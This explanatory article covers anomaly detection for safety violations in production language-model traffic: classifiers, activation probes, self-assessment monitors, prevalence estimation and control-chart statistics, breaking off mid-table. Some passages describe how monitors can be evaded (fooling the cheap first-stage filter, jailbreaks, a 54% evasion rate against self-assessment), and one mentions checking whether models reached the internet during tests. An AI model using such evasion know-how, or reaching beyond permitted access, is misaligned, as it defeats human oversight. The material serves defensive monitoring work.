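# Anomaly detection for safety events in production language model traffic

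## What is being watched, and what counts as abnormal

Anomaly detection is the search for observations that depart from an expected pattern. Companies that serve large language models (programs that generate text in reply to text) apply it to live traffic to find out when people are getting outputs that the company's usage policy forbids, such as working malware or help with a biological weapon. In the basic safety check, a classifier (a model trained to sort text into categories) scores each conversation individually, and the company lets it pass or steps in. Anomaly detection examines the traffic as a whole for higher levels of some kind of misuse than expected, misuse from unusual sources, and activity that no classifier covers.

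### The path of one request

Suppose a user asks a chat application to write an email that looks as if it came from a bank and gets the reader to enter a password. The application puts its system prompt before this request and sends both to the provider. The system prompt contains standing instructions from the developer or the provider.

A filter can block a prompt before the model answers. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes one for the OpenAI models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. It rates text for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm on a scale from safe to high. An optional classifier looks for jailbreaks, prompts that try to get a model past its own restrictions. If a prompt scores too high, the application receives an error instead of an answer. A request for a phishing email fits none of the four harm categories, so this filter would probably let it through.

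Providers also check the model's output. Microsoft's filter can usually withhold the whole answer if the application waits for it to be complete. If the application streams the answer, showing it piece by piece, the filter cuts the stream only once it detects something, and the user keeps whatever has already arrived. For users it already suspects, OpenAI may run extra checks and start the stream only if they pass.

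A live check can also trigger a milder response than blocking. According to *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), Anthropic runs several classifiers in parallel, each one of its Claude models with special prompting or training. When a classifier detects a likely attempt at spam or malware, Anthropic can add instructions to the system prompt to steer the answer in a different direction.

Later analysis depends on the log, and providers do not keep everything. Microsoft stores prompts and outputs separately for human review, but customers with sensitive data can apply for an exemption from both the storage and the review. AI models may still check their text as it passes. Microsoft acknowledges that detection may be less accurate for these customers, and reviewers have no stored text to consult if something odd turns up in their traffic.

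Slower monitors run after the fact. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes offline monitors for Claude Opus 4 that back up real-time blocking classifiers, which at first covered only biological weapons. Because no user is waiting for the offline monitors, Anthropic can use more computation on each conversation and get better accuracy, but these monitors cannot intervene on the spot.

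Human review comes last, if it happens at all. At Microsoft, AI models may review a sample of the flagged material, and an employee steps in when the automated review is unavailable or not confident enough. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company's trained staff read the flagged conversation along with its context and any relevant earlier behaviour, then confirm a violation, escalate the case or dismiss it. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* notes that reports from users and outsiders arrive through a separate channel. These reports are useful because they don't depend on a classifier flagging the conversation first.

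Only checks on the prompt and the output can keep a forbidden answer from reaching the user. Offline monitors, user reports and human review alert someone afterwards, who can then only prevent later violations by issuing a warning, improving a filter or suspending an account. Monitoring of agents (models that carry out actions such as moving or deleting files) falls between these two groups. The checks in OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* run alongside the agent and can halt the conversation, but the agent may already have deleted files by then. For some types of request, the system only sends an alert.

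### The terms, on one example

Take a provider that handles a million conversations a day. Its phishing classifier marks about 2,000 of them on an ordinary day, hardly ever fewer than 1,900 or more than 2,100. (These numbers, and the others in this example, are assumptions.)

A *violation* is a single output, or a conversation containing one, that breaks the provider's usage policy, in this case a usable phishing email. A *flag* is the mark that the classifier puts on a conversation as a possible violation. The classifier may flag a conversation in which a teacher asks for a harmless sample for a course on fraud, and it may miss a violation produced by a cleverly worded request. OpenAI gives a similar caveat for its agent monitor, where a flag means that somebody should review the agent's actions but does not establish that anyone broke a rule.

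The *baseline* is the level and spread of flags to expect at a given time if nothing unusual is happening, here 2,000, give or take about 100. On Tuesday the count reaches 2,600. A temporary rise like this above the baseline is a *burst*. A detector that compares the count with the baseline will raise an *alarm*, which is a decision that the flags, taken together, are abnormal. A *rule-based alert* is simpler. It notifies the team whenever traffic meets a condition someone set in advance, such as 2,500 flags in a day or an uploaded image that matches a known file.

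To learn where the extra 600 flags come from, analysts divide the traffic into *slices*, such as one account, country, topic or model version, and count each slice separately. A *safety event* is a group of violations, or a change in their rate, that calls for a response. For example, the provider has a safety event if analysts discover that a forum has published a prompt that gets the model to write phishing emails.

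A provider can only group traffic by information it records. An application with 100,000 users may look like a single customer to OpenAI, so OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that developers send a safety identifier with every request. This identifier is a stable code for each end user. Microsoft offers its customers a running count of potentially abusive users, which also depends on the user information those customers choose to send.

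### What makes the flags rise

Five causes account for most of the anomalies a provider should expect. They differ in whether violations have really increased, and in where and when the change appears.

| Cause | Violations | Flags | Where the change appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| A method of misuse spreads among users | Rise | Rise, unless the method also gets past the classifier | Many accounts with similar prompts, growing over hours or days |
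| One customer generates violations at scale | Rise | Rise | One account, or a few linked ones |
| A new model or system prompt weakens refusals | Rise | Rise | All accounts on the new version, from the moment of release |
| A blocking filter fails | More of them reach users | Fall if that filter also produced the flags; rise if a separate monitor does | Traffic that passes through that filter |
| The provider updates the classifier | No change | Rise or fall | Wherever the classifier runs, from the moment of the update |

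The spreading method that most worries Anthropic is the universal jailbreak, a prompting strategy that reliably defeats both the model and the classifiers around it. Outside vendors watch public forums and black markets for such methods, so Anthropic may hear of one before the count changes. It tracks single customers separately, and its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) follows individual actors under its own designators. The customer at the centre of a burst may not be the culprit. OpenAI warns developers that some of their users will likely try to use an application for purposes outside its policies, and the developer's account then looks like the source to the provider.

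The nearest published evidence on the effect of a model change is *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), which had language models read ChatGPT conversations and group the faults they found, working from the text alone. The groups reproduced known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, including that GPT-5 handled scenarios that violate OpenAI's content policies better than GPT-4o. An automated reader can therefore detect some effects of a version change in live traffic. It should also be able to detect a release that weakened refusals, but Sheahan reports no such case.

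A failed filter can reduce the number of flags. If Microsoft's filter is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering, and the response includes an error message that the application has to check for. A provider that counted only flags could mistake the failure for a drop in harmful traffic. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an internal setting at Anthropic disabled both blocking and logging for eleven months. A detector should therefore test for unexplained drops as well as rises, and the provider should count how many requests each filter has processed.

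Classifier updates are routine, and a burst often prompts one. When Anthropic discovers a jailbreak, it can have a language model generate many similar attacks and train a classifier on them, aiming to close the gap within days to weeks. Flags from before and after such an update are not comparable. Updates also tend to coincide with other changes. Anthropic introduced its new real-time classifiers as part of the launch of Claude Opus 4, so a jump in flags that week could have come from the model, the classifiers or both. Rerunning the old classifier on a sample of new conversations would separate these causes, though this again requires stored text. If the old classifier also finds more than it used to, the conversations have changed.

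### Three kinds of abnormality

Tuesday's 2,600 phishing flags are an unusually high count of a known kind of event. A written rule can catch this, as the threshold of 2,500 does here, but it is crude. It would miss a count of 2,300, which is also far outside the usual range, and it would trigger every day if ordinary traffic grew by a third. Still, someone who knows the usual level can set a threshold that works for a while.

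Now suppose a company that sells homework help to schools, which normally produces 3 phishing flags a day, produces 60. The total rises from 2,000 to 2,057, well inside the normal range. This is a known kind of misuse in an unusual place. A rule of "50 flags from any one account" would catch it, but would also go off every day for a security firm that writes 200 sample phishing emails for staff training. The right threshold therefore depends on the account. With 40,000 accounts, each further divided by topic and model version, there are too many thresholds to set by hand, so the provider has to estimate what is normal for each slice from that slice's history or from similar slices. Anthropic does something similar when its investigators compare spikes in an account's activity with typical account usage.

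The same contrast appears in *V.8 Monitoring and Anomaly Detection*, a short chapter of requirements for applications built on language models. It requires operators to watch for "deviations from typical output patterns" and to set alerts for canary tokens, unique strings planted in a prompt so that their appearance elsewhere reveals a leak. Anyone can implement the canary alert in an afternoon, but most of the work in detecting deviations is quantifying what counts as "typical".

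The remaining case is misuse of a kind not seen before. Child sexual abuse material, a harm on every provider's list, shows how far rules and trained classifiers reach. A rule compares the hash of an uploaded image (a short digital fingerprint) with a database of hashes of known files. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent NCMEC, the American clearing house for such reports, 12,614 reports based on hash matches and 2,018 more from a classifier for material without a confirmed hash. The classifier can detect new images, but only of a harm that somebody had already named and collected examples of. Misuse that nobody has named has no hash or training set, so its flag count can stay at zero however common it becomes.

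The remaining task is to describe ordinary traffic well enough that an unfamiliar group of conversations stands out. Sheahan's study is a partial example. It used models to examine conversations in which the user's mood worsened and work out what had gone wrong, without a list of faults to look for. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain breaches of OpenAI's specification for model behaviour, which makes them a useful place to start but doesn't prove that any one of them contains a breach. The study focused more on errors by the model than on misuse by people. It did find one likely scam, because the user's pleas for money read like distress, and Sheahan calls it "a fortunate catch". Most unfamiliar traffic is innocent, such as the new activity at the start of a school term, so a person or a capable model still has to read what stands out.

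### Why count outputs that somebody has already dealt with

Suppose the provider handles every phishing flag correctly, withholding the email and warning the account holder, so that all 2,600 of Tuesday's cases are closed. A reviewer who read them one by one could easily miss the increase of 600 from Monday, since each case looks much like Monday's. The reviewer would have to compare the two days' totals to see it.

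It is unlikely that 600 people independently started phishing on the same day. A rise that size suggests a shared cause, which a single fix may address, such as patching the classifier against one prompt, suspending one customer, or withdrawing one model version. Repetition is also evidence about intent. Microsoft gives more weight to recurring jailbreak attempts when it scores customers, because a customer might have one prompt blocked by accident, but not forty.

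In some cases, a single conversation is enough to warrant action. For example, OpenAI notifies the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible danger to others.

In the remaining cases, the strongest reason to count flags is that the classifier misses some violations, and nobody has dealt with those outputs. If the phishing classifier catches 90% of violations and all 600 extra flags are correct, there were about 667 extra violations, and about 67 phishing emails reached the people who asked for them. The true figure may well be higher, because a method that spreads quickly probably gets past the classifier more often than the old ones did.

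## Turning conversations into flags and rates

The flags in the phishing example came from a classifier, but a provider can produce flags in other ways. It can apply a small formula to the main model's internal activations as the model runs, have a general-purpose model review a sample of conversations using written instructions, or have the model that held the conversation assess it afterwards. These methods can add as little as about a thousandth to the computation, while a large separate classifier can add a quarter. All of them flag some harmless conversations, and because violations are rare, the false flags can easily outnumber the correct ones.

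### Separate classifiers

A separate classifier scores each conversation, and the provider flags those that score above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more violations but also flags more harmless conversations. Anthropic chose a wider "safety margin" for Claude Fable 5 than for its other models. This margin is the range of harmless and low-risk requests that the filters block as a precaution. Widening it raises the number of flags even if users behave the same.

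A classifier's running cost depends mainly on its size. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) estimates that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to guard the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to running costs. A real-time classifier also has to keep up with the answer, which favours a small one. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) acknowledges that the company's production classifiers were smaller than those it had put through large-scale red-teaming (organised attempts to break a safeguard), and so might be less robust.

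One way to save computation is to run a small classifier on every conversation and a larger one only on those the small one flags. The average computation per harmless conversation is then the small classifier's computation, plus the larger one's times the fraction of harmless conversations that reach it. Suppose the small classifier uses 0.1% of the main model's computation and sends 5% of harmless conversations to a classifier as large as the main model. The total is 0.1% + 0.05 × 100%, or 5.1% of the main model's computation. Cunningham and colleagues cut computation more than tenfold this way without losing much accuracy.

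Anthropic used the same arrangement on its own internal transcripts to find out whether its models had reached the internet during tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a simple scan for signs such as public IP addresses went through 481 million transcripts and passed on 9.2 million, or 1.9%, for Claude to read. In any such pipeline, the strong model never receives what the weak one has dismissed, so an attacker only has to fool the weak one.

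### Probes

A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, its activations, and computes a new list in every layer. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Training the probe means finding weights that give harmful examples high scores and harmless ones low scores. The probe adds very little computation because the main model computes the activations anyway.

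A probe's performance depends heavily on how it combines the tokens. Cunningham and colleagues tested several versions on prompts about biological weapons. The version that averaged activations over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest separate classifier, because averaging over a long text dilutes a short dangerous passage. A better version scores each token and keeps a running average, giving half the weight to the newest score and half to the previous average. The final score is the highest value this average reaches. If three consecutive tokens score 0.9 after text that scores 0, the average rises to 0.45, 0.68 and then 0.79, regardless of the prompt's length.

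This probe did at least as well as a separate classifier that uses 2% as much computation as the main model, while using an assumed 0.1%. Retraining a copy of just the model's last layer did better, matching the classifier that uses 25% while using an assumed 4% or so. Both assumed figures are illustrative because Anthropic keeps the architecture of its models secret.

Later work applies probes to agents and to answers still in progress. The monitor in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) compares the agent's internal state at each monitored step with one learned direction, which for the open-weight model Qwen3-8B is a list of 4,096 numbers. In the tests, the monitor ran the whole context through the agent's model again, but a version built into the agent would only have to do the final multiplication with that direction. *AERIC* (2026)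 is stricter and limits the monitor to what the model has already computed up to the current token, with no extra pass or second model. Such a monitor can raise a flag before the answer is complete.

Probes make it hard to keep a stable count because activations differ from model to model. Each new version of the model requires changing the classifier, which breaks the comparison with earlier counts. Probes' resistance to attack is also uncertain. The red-teamers whose prompts Cunningham and colleagues used had attacked other models and knew nothing about the probes, so the results don't show how the probes would hold up against someone trying to evade them.

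### Models with written instructions

A general-purpose language model can classify conversations using the provider's written definition of a violation, without training examples. If this model is as large as the main one and reads everything, it adds roughly the cost of processing every conversation a second time, so the method is better suited to samples. A 1% sample of a million conversations contains 10,000. If one conversation in a thousand contains a violation, the sample will include about ten. That is enough for a rough estimate of the overall rate, but the sample may contain no examples of a rare harm, and it leaves about 99% of all violations unchecked.

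The provider also has to decide how much of the conversation the model sees. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) uses one prompt that contains a single message from the assistant and two that contain the whole transcript so far. A monitor that reads one message at a time may miss a harmful task that a user has split into harmless-looking requests, such as for a page in a bank's colours, then a login form, then a reminder about an overdue payment.

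The benchmark's instructions also require the monitor to judge the assistant's own action rather than the requests it received. A refused request for a phishing email is an attempt at misuse but not a violation, so a monitor that judges requests will raise more flags than one that judges outputs. Either count can be useful if the provider uses it consistently.

### Self-assessment

Anthropic now also has the main model assess its own conversations. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe a system that appends a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, something like "Please reflect on the safety of this conversation". Claude replies with a compact assessment containing:

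- whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request
- what kind of harm it involves
- a priority score for human review
- whether Claude refused
- one sentence on what led to the assessment

Users don't see any of this. Business Today, an Indian business magazine, reports that the system has run since June on a large portion of Claude's traffic and is available on every Claude model released since Fable 5. It only marks conversations for later review, so Anthropic still relies on its real-time filters to block conversations.

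Self-assessment takes little extra computation because of the KV cache, which stores a model's intermediate results for text it has already processed. Claude only has to read the new instruction and write a few tokens, while a separate classifier has to read the conversation from the beginning. Prothom Alo's *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড*, a Bengali press report, gives figures of ten extra tokens per check and less than 2% more computation, compared with about 24% for Anthropic's earlier safeguards and up to 16% for OpenAI's. Ten tokens are too few for a one-sentence explanation, so that figure presumably applies to conversations where Claude finds nothing to explain.

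Zhang and colleagues compared self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 with a stronger classifier, also a model with written instructions. At a false positive rate of 1%, self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations that this classifier had marked as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement between two models, but measuring sensitivity would require a comparison with verified violations. If the stronger classifier catches 90% of violations and all its flags are correct, self-assessment catches at least 70% of all violations, plus an unknown share of the 10% that the stronger classifier missed. Its sensitivity is then between 70% and 80%, probably near the low end, because a request disguised well enough to get past one language model will often get past another. The 78% also refers to potentially harmful conversations, which can include refused requests,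 and Claude's refusals mean these are not violations.

Some evidence suggests that the method extends beyond the harms it was trained on. Prothom Alo reports that Claude still caught 90% of fraud and cyberattack examples when researchers left them out of the training data. Zhang and colleagues also credit self-assessment with finding large-scale misuse that other methods had missed, and press reports mention one such case involving a customer in August.

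Self-assessment may fail when an attacker has persuaded the model to cooperate, because the same model then judges the conversation. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, points out that a small separate classifier understands less but is isolated from whatever persuaded the main model. Self-assessment may still work in such cases, because judging an answer is a different task from giving it, and models sometimes recognise a request as harmful after they have answered it. But ABP Live, a Hindi news site, reports that attackers evaded self-assessment in 54% of cases in an internal cybersecurity test where it was the only safeguard. This was considerably better than no safeguard but weaker than real-time blocking. The 78% is therefore a poor guide to what self-assessment catches when users actively try to evade it.

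| Source of flags | Extra computation | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Large separate classifier (Cunningham and colleagues) | About 25% | Close to a classifier as large as the main model |
| Running-average probe (Cunningham and colleagues) | About 0.1%, illustrative | Between classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| One retrained layer (Cunningham and colleagues) | About 4%, illustrative | Similar to the classifier costing 25% |
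| Self-assessment (Zhang and colleagues; cost from Prothom Alo) | Under 2% | 78% agreement with a stronger classifier, 94% on high-priority cases |

The last row isn't comparable with the others. Cunningham and colleagues used Claude 3 generation models and a test set about a single harm, with labels fixed in advance. Self-assessment covers many harms on a current model, and its score depends on which conversations the stronger classifier selected.

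### From violations to flags

The provider with a million conversations a day could also monitor for violations of its whole usage policy instead of phishing alone. We assume that 0.1% of conversations contain a violation, and that the monitor has a sensitivity of 78% and a false positive rate of 1%. The sensitivity and false positive rate are the published figures for self-assessment, which we use as if the stronger classifier were always right.

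Some flags come from violations and the rest from harmless conversations:

flag rate = sensitivity × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

The monitor correctly flags 780 of the 1,000 violations and wrongly flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless conversations. Only 7.2% of the 10,770 flags are correct because harmless conversations outnumber violations 999 to 1, so wrongly flagging even 1% of them produces far more false flags than correct ones.

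Now suppose the number of violations doubles overnight.

| False positive rate | Violations | Correct flags | False flags | Total flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 780 | 9,990 | 10,770 | 7.2% |
| 1% | 2,000 | 1,560 | 9,980 | 11,540 | 13.5% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 780 | 100 | 880 | 88.6% |
| 0.01% | 2,000 | 1,560 | 100 | 1,660 | 94.0% |

At a 1% false positive rate, the total rises by only 7%. If it normally varied by 5% from day to day, as the phishing count does, this would barely stand out. At 0.01%, the same doubling raises the total by 89%. In general, the percentage rise in flags is roughly the percentage rise in violations times the precision, because only the correct flags increase. (This is the precision of single flags. An alarm based on thousands of them can be much more reliable than any one flag.)

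Lowering the false positive rate usually lowers sensitivity too, but it may still be worthwhile. Suppose a stricter threshold reduces the false positive rate to 0.01% and sensitivity to 40%. An ordinary day then produces about 500 flags, and a day with twice as many violations produces about 900. The stricter threshold misses more violations, but this 80% rise makes the doubling much easier to detect. Both thresholds can use the same score, so the provider can use the looser one to select conversations for review and the stricter one for counting. However, the strict count will mostly reflect blatant violations and could miss a rise in subtle ones.

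It is hard to verify that a monitor has a false positive rate of 0.01%. Cunningham and colleagues measured accuracy at false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. Comparing the monitor with another classifier doesn't settle it either. If that classifier misses 100 of the 1,000 violations and the monitor flags 78 of them, the comparison counts all 78 as false flags. A monitor with no false flags would then appear to have a false positive rate of about 0.008%.

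The formula also assumes that sensitivity stays the same when violations rise, which may not be true if the additional 1,000 violations come from a new jailbreak. If self-assessment caught only 46% of them, in line with the 54% evasion rate in the cybersecurity test, total flags would rise by 4% instead of 7% at a 1% false positive rate.

### From flags back to violations

The provider knows the flag rate and wants to know the prevalence. Solving the formula for prevalence gives:

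prevalence = (flag rate − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the example, the flag rate is 1.077%. Subtracting 1% leaves 0.077%, and dividing by 0.77 gives 0.1%, the prevalence assumed at the start.

Subtracting the false positive rate removes nearly all of the flag rate, so a small error in the false positive rate has a large effect on the estimated prevalence. Suppose the provider assumes a false positive rate of 1% but the true rate is 1.1%, perhaps because a popular new game has people discussing explosives. The monitor flags 11,769 conversations, and the estimated prevalence is 0.23%, more than double the true 0.1%. If the true false positive rate is 0.9%, the estimate is −0.03%, which is impossible. An error in sensitivity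 has a much smaller effect. If the monitor catches 70% of violations instead of the assumed 78%, the estimate falls from 0.1% to 0.09%.

Chance adds more error, especially in small slices. With a million conversations, random variation in the number of flags moves the estimate by about 0.026 percentage points in either direction (a 95% range). With 10,000 conversations, it moves the estimate by 0.26 points, well over twice the prevalence. A slice of that size should produce about 108 flags on an average day, but on roughly one day in five it will produce fewer than 100, and the estimate will be negative. Reporting zero instead on those days pushes the average of many estimates above the true value.

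A weak monitor makes the prevalence estimate less reliable. If its sensitivity is 5% and its false positive rate is 1%, the provider divides by the difference, 0.04, which multiplies any error in the flag rate by 25. If the two rates are equal, the monitor flags violations no more often than anything else, and the flag rate contains no information about prevalence.

The correction is more reliable for estimating changes in violations than for estimating their level. If the false positive rate is the same on Monday and Tuesday, it cancels out when the provider compares the two days. In the example, dividing the 770 extra flags by 0.77 gives 1,000 extra violations, give or take a few, whether the false positive rate is 0.9% or 1.1%. In the jailbreak case, where the monitor catches only 46% of the new violations, the same calculation gives about 580 instead of 1,000, so the provider would notice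 the rise but underestimate it.

### Labelling a sample by hand

To find out how common violations are without relying on assumed error rates, people have to read conversations. Reading a random sample is inefficient, because 999 out of 1,000 conversations are harmless. In stratified sampling, the provider divides the day's traffic into flagged and unflagged conversations, draws a random sample from each group, and scales up the number of violations readers find in each sample to the size of its group.

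If reviewers read 1,000 of the 10,770 flagged conversations and find 72 violations, the estimate for all the flagged conversations is 775 violations. The standard formula for the 95% confidence interval (a range calculated so that it contains the true value in 95% of repeated samples) is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of violations in the sample and n is the sample size. Here the interval is 7.2% ± 1.6 percentage points, or 775 ± 173 violations.

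The reviewers also read 10,000 of the 989,230 unflagged conversations and find two violations. Each conversation they read represents about 99 unflagged ones, which suggests about 198 missed violations. The standard formula for an interval fails for such small counts and would give a range that starts below zero. An exact interval for a count of two is 0.24 to 7.2, which scales up to between 24 and 715 missed violations.

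Together, the two samples give an estimate of 973 violations. To combine the uncertainties, the provider squares the two margins below the estimate, adds them and takes the square root, then does the same for the margins above. The interval is about 730 to 1,520 violations, or a prevalence between 0.07% and 0.15%. A simple random sample of the same size, 11,000 conversations, would contain about 11 violations and give an interval of about 500 to 1,790.

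Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the unflagged conversations. If the reviewers had read only 1,000 of them, they would most likely have found no violations, and there could still have been nearly 3,000 in the rest. The most efficient split for estimating prevalence, called Neyman allocation, puts about five out of six labels in the unflagged group here, even though reviewers find a violation every few minutes in the flagged group. The provider can improve the estimate further by separating out conversations that scored just below the threshold and reading more of those, since missed violations are probably concentrated there.

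The same labels give an estimate of the monitor's sensitivity, 775 out of 973, or 80%. But if the number of missed violations could be anywhere from 24 to 715, the sensitivity could range from 97% down to 52%. Eleven thousand hand-labelled conversations are too few to tell an excellent monitor from a mediocre one, which helps explain why Anthropic compared self-assessment with another classifier.

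Labelling mistakes can also swamp the estimate. If reviewers wrongly label one in a thousand harmless conversations as a violation, the unflagged sample will contain ten false violations, which scale up to almost 1,000 in the estimate. A second person should therefore check every apparent violation in that sample. Customers whose text the provider doesn't store are missing from both samples, so the estimate doesn't cover them.

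Labels are much better for estimating the false positive rate. If 775 of the 10,770 flags are correct, about 9,995 are false, which is 1% of harmless conversations, with a margin of 0.017 percentage points. Estimating the rate that precisely from randomly chosen harmless conversations would take about 1.3 million labels. A provider could label 1,000 flags each week and use the resulting rate to convert daily flag counts into estimates of prevalence. During a burst it would need to label a fresh sample, because it can't tell from last week's rate whether the extra flags are violations or a new kind of harmless conversation that the monitor wrongly flags.

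## Statistical tests for a rise in the count

In the running example, a doubling of violations raises the monitor's daily flags from 10,770 to 11,540. Whether this deserves an alarm depends on how much the count varies on ordinary days. This is usually measured by the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance between a day's count and the average. If flags occur independently, the standard deviation is the square root of the average, here 104. The rise of 770 is then 7.4 standard deviations, which would practically never happen by chance. But if the underlying level also varies by 5% from day to day, the standard deviation is 548 and the rise is only 1.4 standard deviations, so about one ordinary day in twelve would have a count at least that high.

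The provider needs a good baseline before it chooses a test. The tests differ mainly in how they use counts from earlier days. Some evaluate each day's count separately, while others combine evidence from several days and can detect a rise of 1.4 standard deviations if it lasts.

### Building a baseline

The provider first divides the number of flags by the number of conversations, so that busy days don't look like bursts. On a day with 1.07 million conversations, 11,540 flags come to 10,785 per million, which is an ordinary rate.

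Next, the provider accounts for the time of day and the day of the week. Students and office workers use a model on different schedules, so the share of flagged conversations changes over the week. A simple model multiplies a few factors:

expected flags = conversations × average flag rate × weekday factor × hour factor

If the flag rate on Sundays is usually 15% above average, the Sunday factor is 1.15. The provider can estimate the factors from several weeks of history with a regression that models the logarithm of the expected count. Estimating seven weekday factors and 24 hour factors takes much less history than estimating separate averages for all 168 hours of the week, but this approach is accurate only if flags follow the same hourly pattern every day, so that Saturday night differs from Saturday afternoon by the same ratio as Tuesday night differs from Tuesday afternoon.

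Past events also have to come out of the history. A simple method called EARS C1, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention developed for disease reports, shows why. It raises an alarm when a count exceeds this limit:

limit = mean of the last 7 days + z × standard deviation of those 7 days

The setting z determines how many ordinary days exceed the limit, about 5% if z is 1.645. Suppose the phishing classifier produces between 1,950 and 2,050 flags on six days and 2,600 on the Tuesday of the burst. If Tuesday had been ordinary, Wednesday's limit would be about 2,050. The burst raises it to about 2,460, so phishing flags could stay 20% above normal without another alarm. Salmon, Schumacher and Höhle (2014), in *Monitoring Count Time Series in R*, show the same effect in German reports of salmonella. After a 2011 outbreak from contaminated sprouts, the limit was so high that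 a smaller outbreak would have gone undetected.

The provider should exclude from the baseline only the days on which it confirmed an event. Discarding every high count makes the baseline too narrow. For example, removing the highest 5% of ordinary days lowers both the average and the standard deviation, so a limit three standard deviations above the average produces about three and a half times as many false alarms.

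### Why the count varies more than chance predicts

The simplest model for counts is the Poisson distribution, which assumes independent events. Its variance equals its mean. Real counts usually vary more than this, which statisticians call overdispersion.

One cause is that flags come in clusters. If every account that triggers the monitor does so ten times in a day, the provider is in effect counting 1,077 accounts. The variance is then ten times the mean, and the standard deviation is 328 instead of 104. Another cause is that the expected count changes, for example when a news story about a poisoning leads thousands of people to ask about toxins.

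Two common models allow for the extra variation:

- quasi-Poisson: variance = φ × mean
- negative binomial: variance = mean + a × mean²

The provider can estimate φ from past days by squaring the difference between each day's actual and expected counts, dividing by the expected count, and averaging the results. In the example, the quasi-Poisson model with φ = 28 and the negative binomial model with a = 0.0025 both give the standard deviation of 548. For a smaller slice with 108 flags a day, however, the same settings give a standard deviation of 55 under the quasi-Poisson model and 12 under the negative binomial. The negative binomial fits better if the level moves by the same percentage in every slice, and the quasi-Poisson fits better if flags come in clusters of similar size.

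Overdispersion matters most for large counts. As a count grows, independent variation becomes a smaller percentage of it, but a 5% change in the underlying level is still 5%. *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks* tested detectors on 959 series of disease reports and found that false positive rates rose substantially with the baseline count, which overdispersion may partly explain. An algorithm from Britain's Health Protection Agency typically had about twice the false positive rate of the negative binomial and quasi-Poisson algorithms.

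### Average run length and detection delay

A detector that runs every day will eventually raise a false alarm. Its average run length is the mean number of observations before it raises an alarm. When no event is under way, this is the mean gap between false alarms. Detection delay is the time from the start of an event to the alarm. A good detector has a long average run length on ordinary traffic and a short detection delay during an event.

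*Sequential Change Point Detection via Denoising Score Matching* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the average run length as the expected value of T, the time of the alarm, when no change ever occurs. It measures delay in the worst case, using the start time and preceding data that make the expected delay longest, because the detector's statistic may be low when the event starts.

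A detector with an average run length of 370 days is more likely than not to raise a false alarm within a year. In a simulation by SigmaXL, a maker of statistics software, half of the false alarms at that setting came within 255 days. The time between false alarms also depends on how often the provider counts events. A detector with an average run length of 931 observations raises a false alarm about every two and a half years on daily counts, but about every 39 days on hourly counts.

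### Fixed limits and moving averages

The oldest control chart, the Shewhart chart, compares each count with a fixed limit:

alarm if count > baseline + L × standard deviation

With the usual setting of L = 3, the limit in the example is 12,415 flags. If the counts follow a normal distribution, one ordinary day in 741 exceeds it. After the doubling, the average count is 11,540, and about one day in 18 exceeds the limit. The chart would detect a sudden jump to 14,000 on the same day, but it tests each day's count separately, so ten slightly high days in a row are treated as no stronger evidence of a rise than one.

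Fixed limits are also unreliable for small counts, where the Poisson distribution is lopsided. A slice that averages 2 flags a day has a limit of 6.2. It reaches 7 flags about once in 221 days, so false alarms are more than three times as frequent as they would be under a normal distribution.

The exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, gives the chart a memory:

new average = λ × today's count + (1 − λ) × previous average

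alarm if average > baseline + L × standard deviation × √(λ / (2 − λ))

The setting λ, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly old counts lose influence. The second formula gives the limit once the chart has run for a few weeks. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, uses λ = 0.2 and L = 2.938, which give an average run length of 465 when the chart is used to detect both rises and falls. In the example, the limit for the average is 11,307. If the average starts at 10,770 and every count after the doubling is 11,540, the average passes the limit on the sixth day.

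The main weakness is that no single setting suits every event. A chart with a small λ detects small, lasting rises but reacts slowly to a large one, especially if the average was below the baseline when the event began. In the textbook's comparison, a chart with λ = 0.4 takes an average of 1.39 observations to detect a shift of four standard deviations, almost as fast as a fixed limit, which takes 1.19. For a shift of half a standard deviation, the same chart takes 58 observations, while one with λ = 0.2 takes 40.

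### The cumulative sum

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up how far each count lies above the baseline. A plain sum would wander further from zero over time even on ordinary traffic, so the method subtracts a small allowance every day and resets the sum to zero whenever it would become negative:

new sum = max(0, previous sum + z − k)

alarm if the sum > h

Here z is the day's distance from the baseline in standard deviations. *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) recommends setting the allowance k to half the shift the provider wants to detect. A common choice is k = 0.5, for a shift of one standard deviation. The threshold h determines how much evidence the alarm requires.

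The table applies k = 0.5 and h = 5 to nine days of made-up counts. The doubling begins on day 4, and the mean count from that day onward is 11,540. The last column contains the EWMA with λ = 0.2, for comparison.

| Day | Flags | z | CUSUM | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,500 | −0.49 | 0 | 10,716 |
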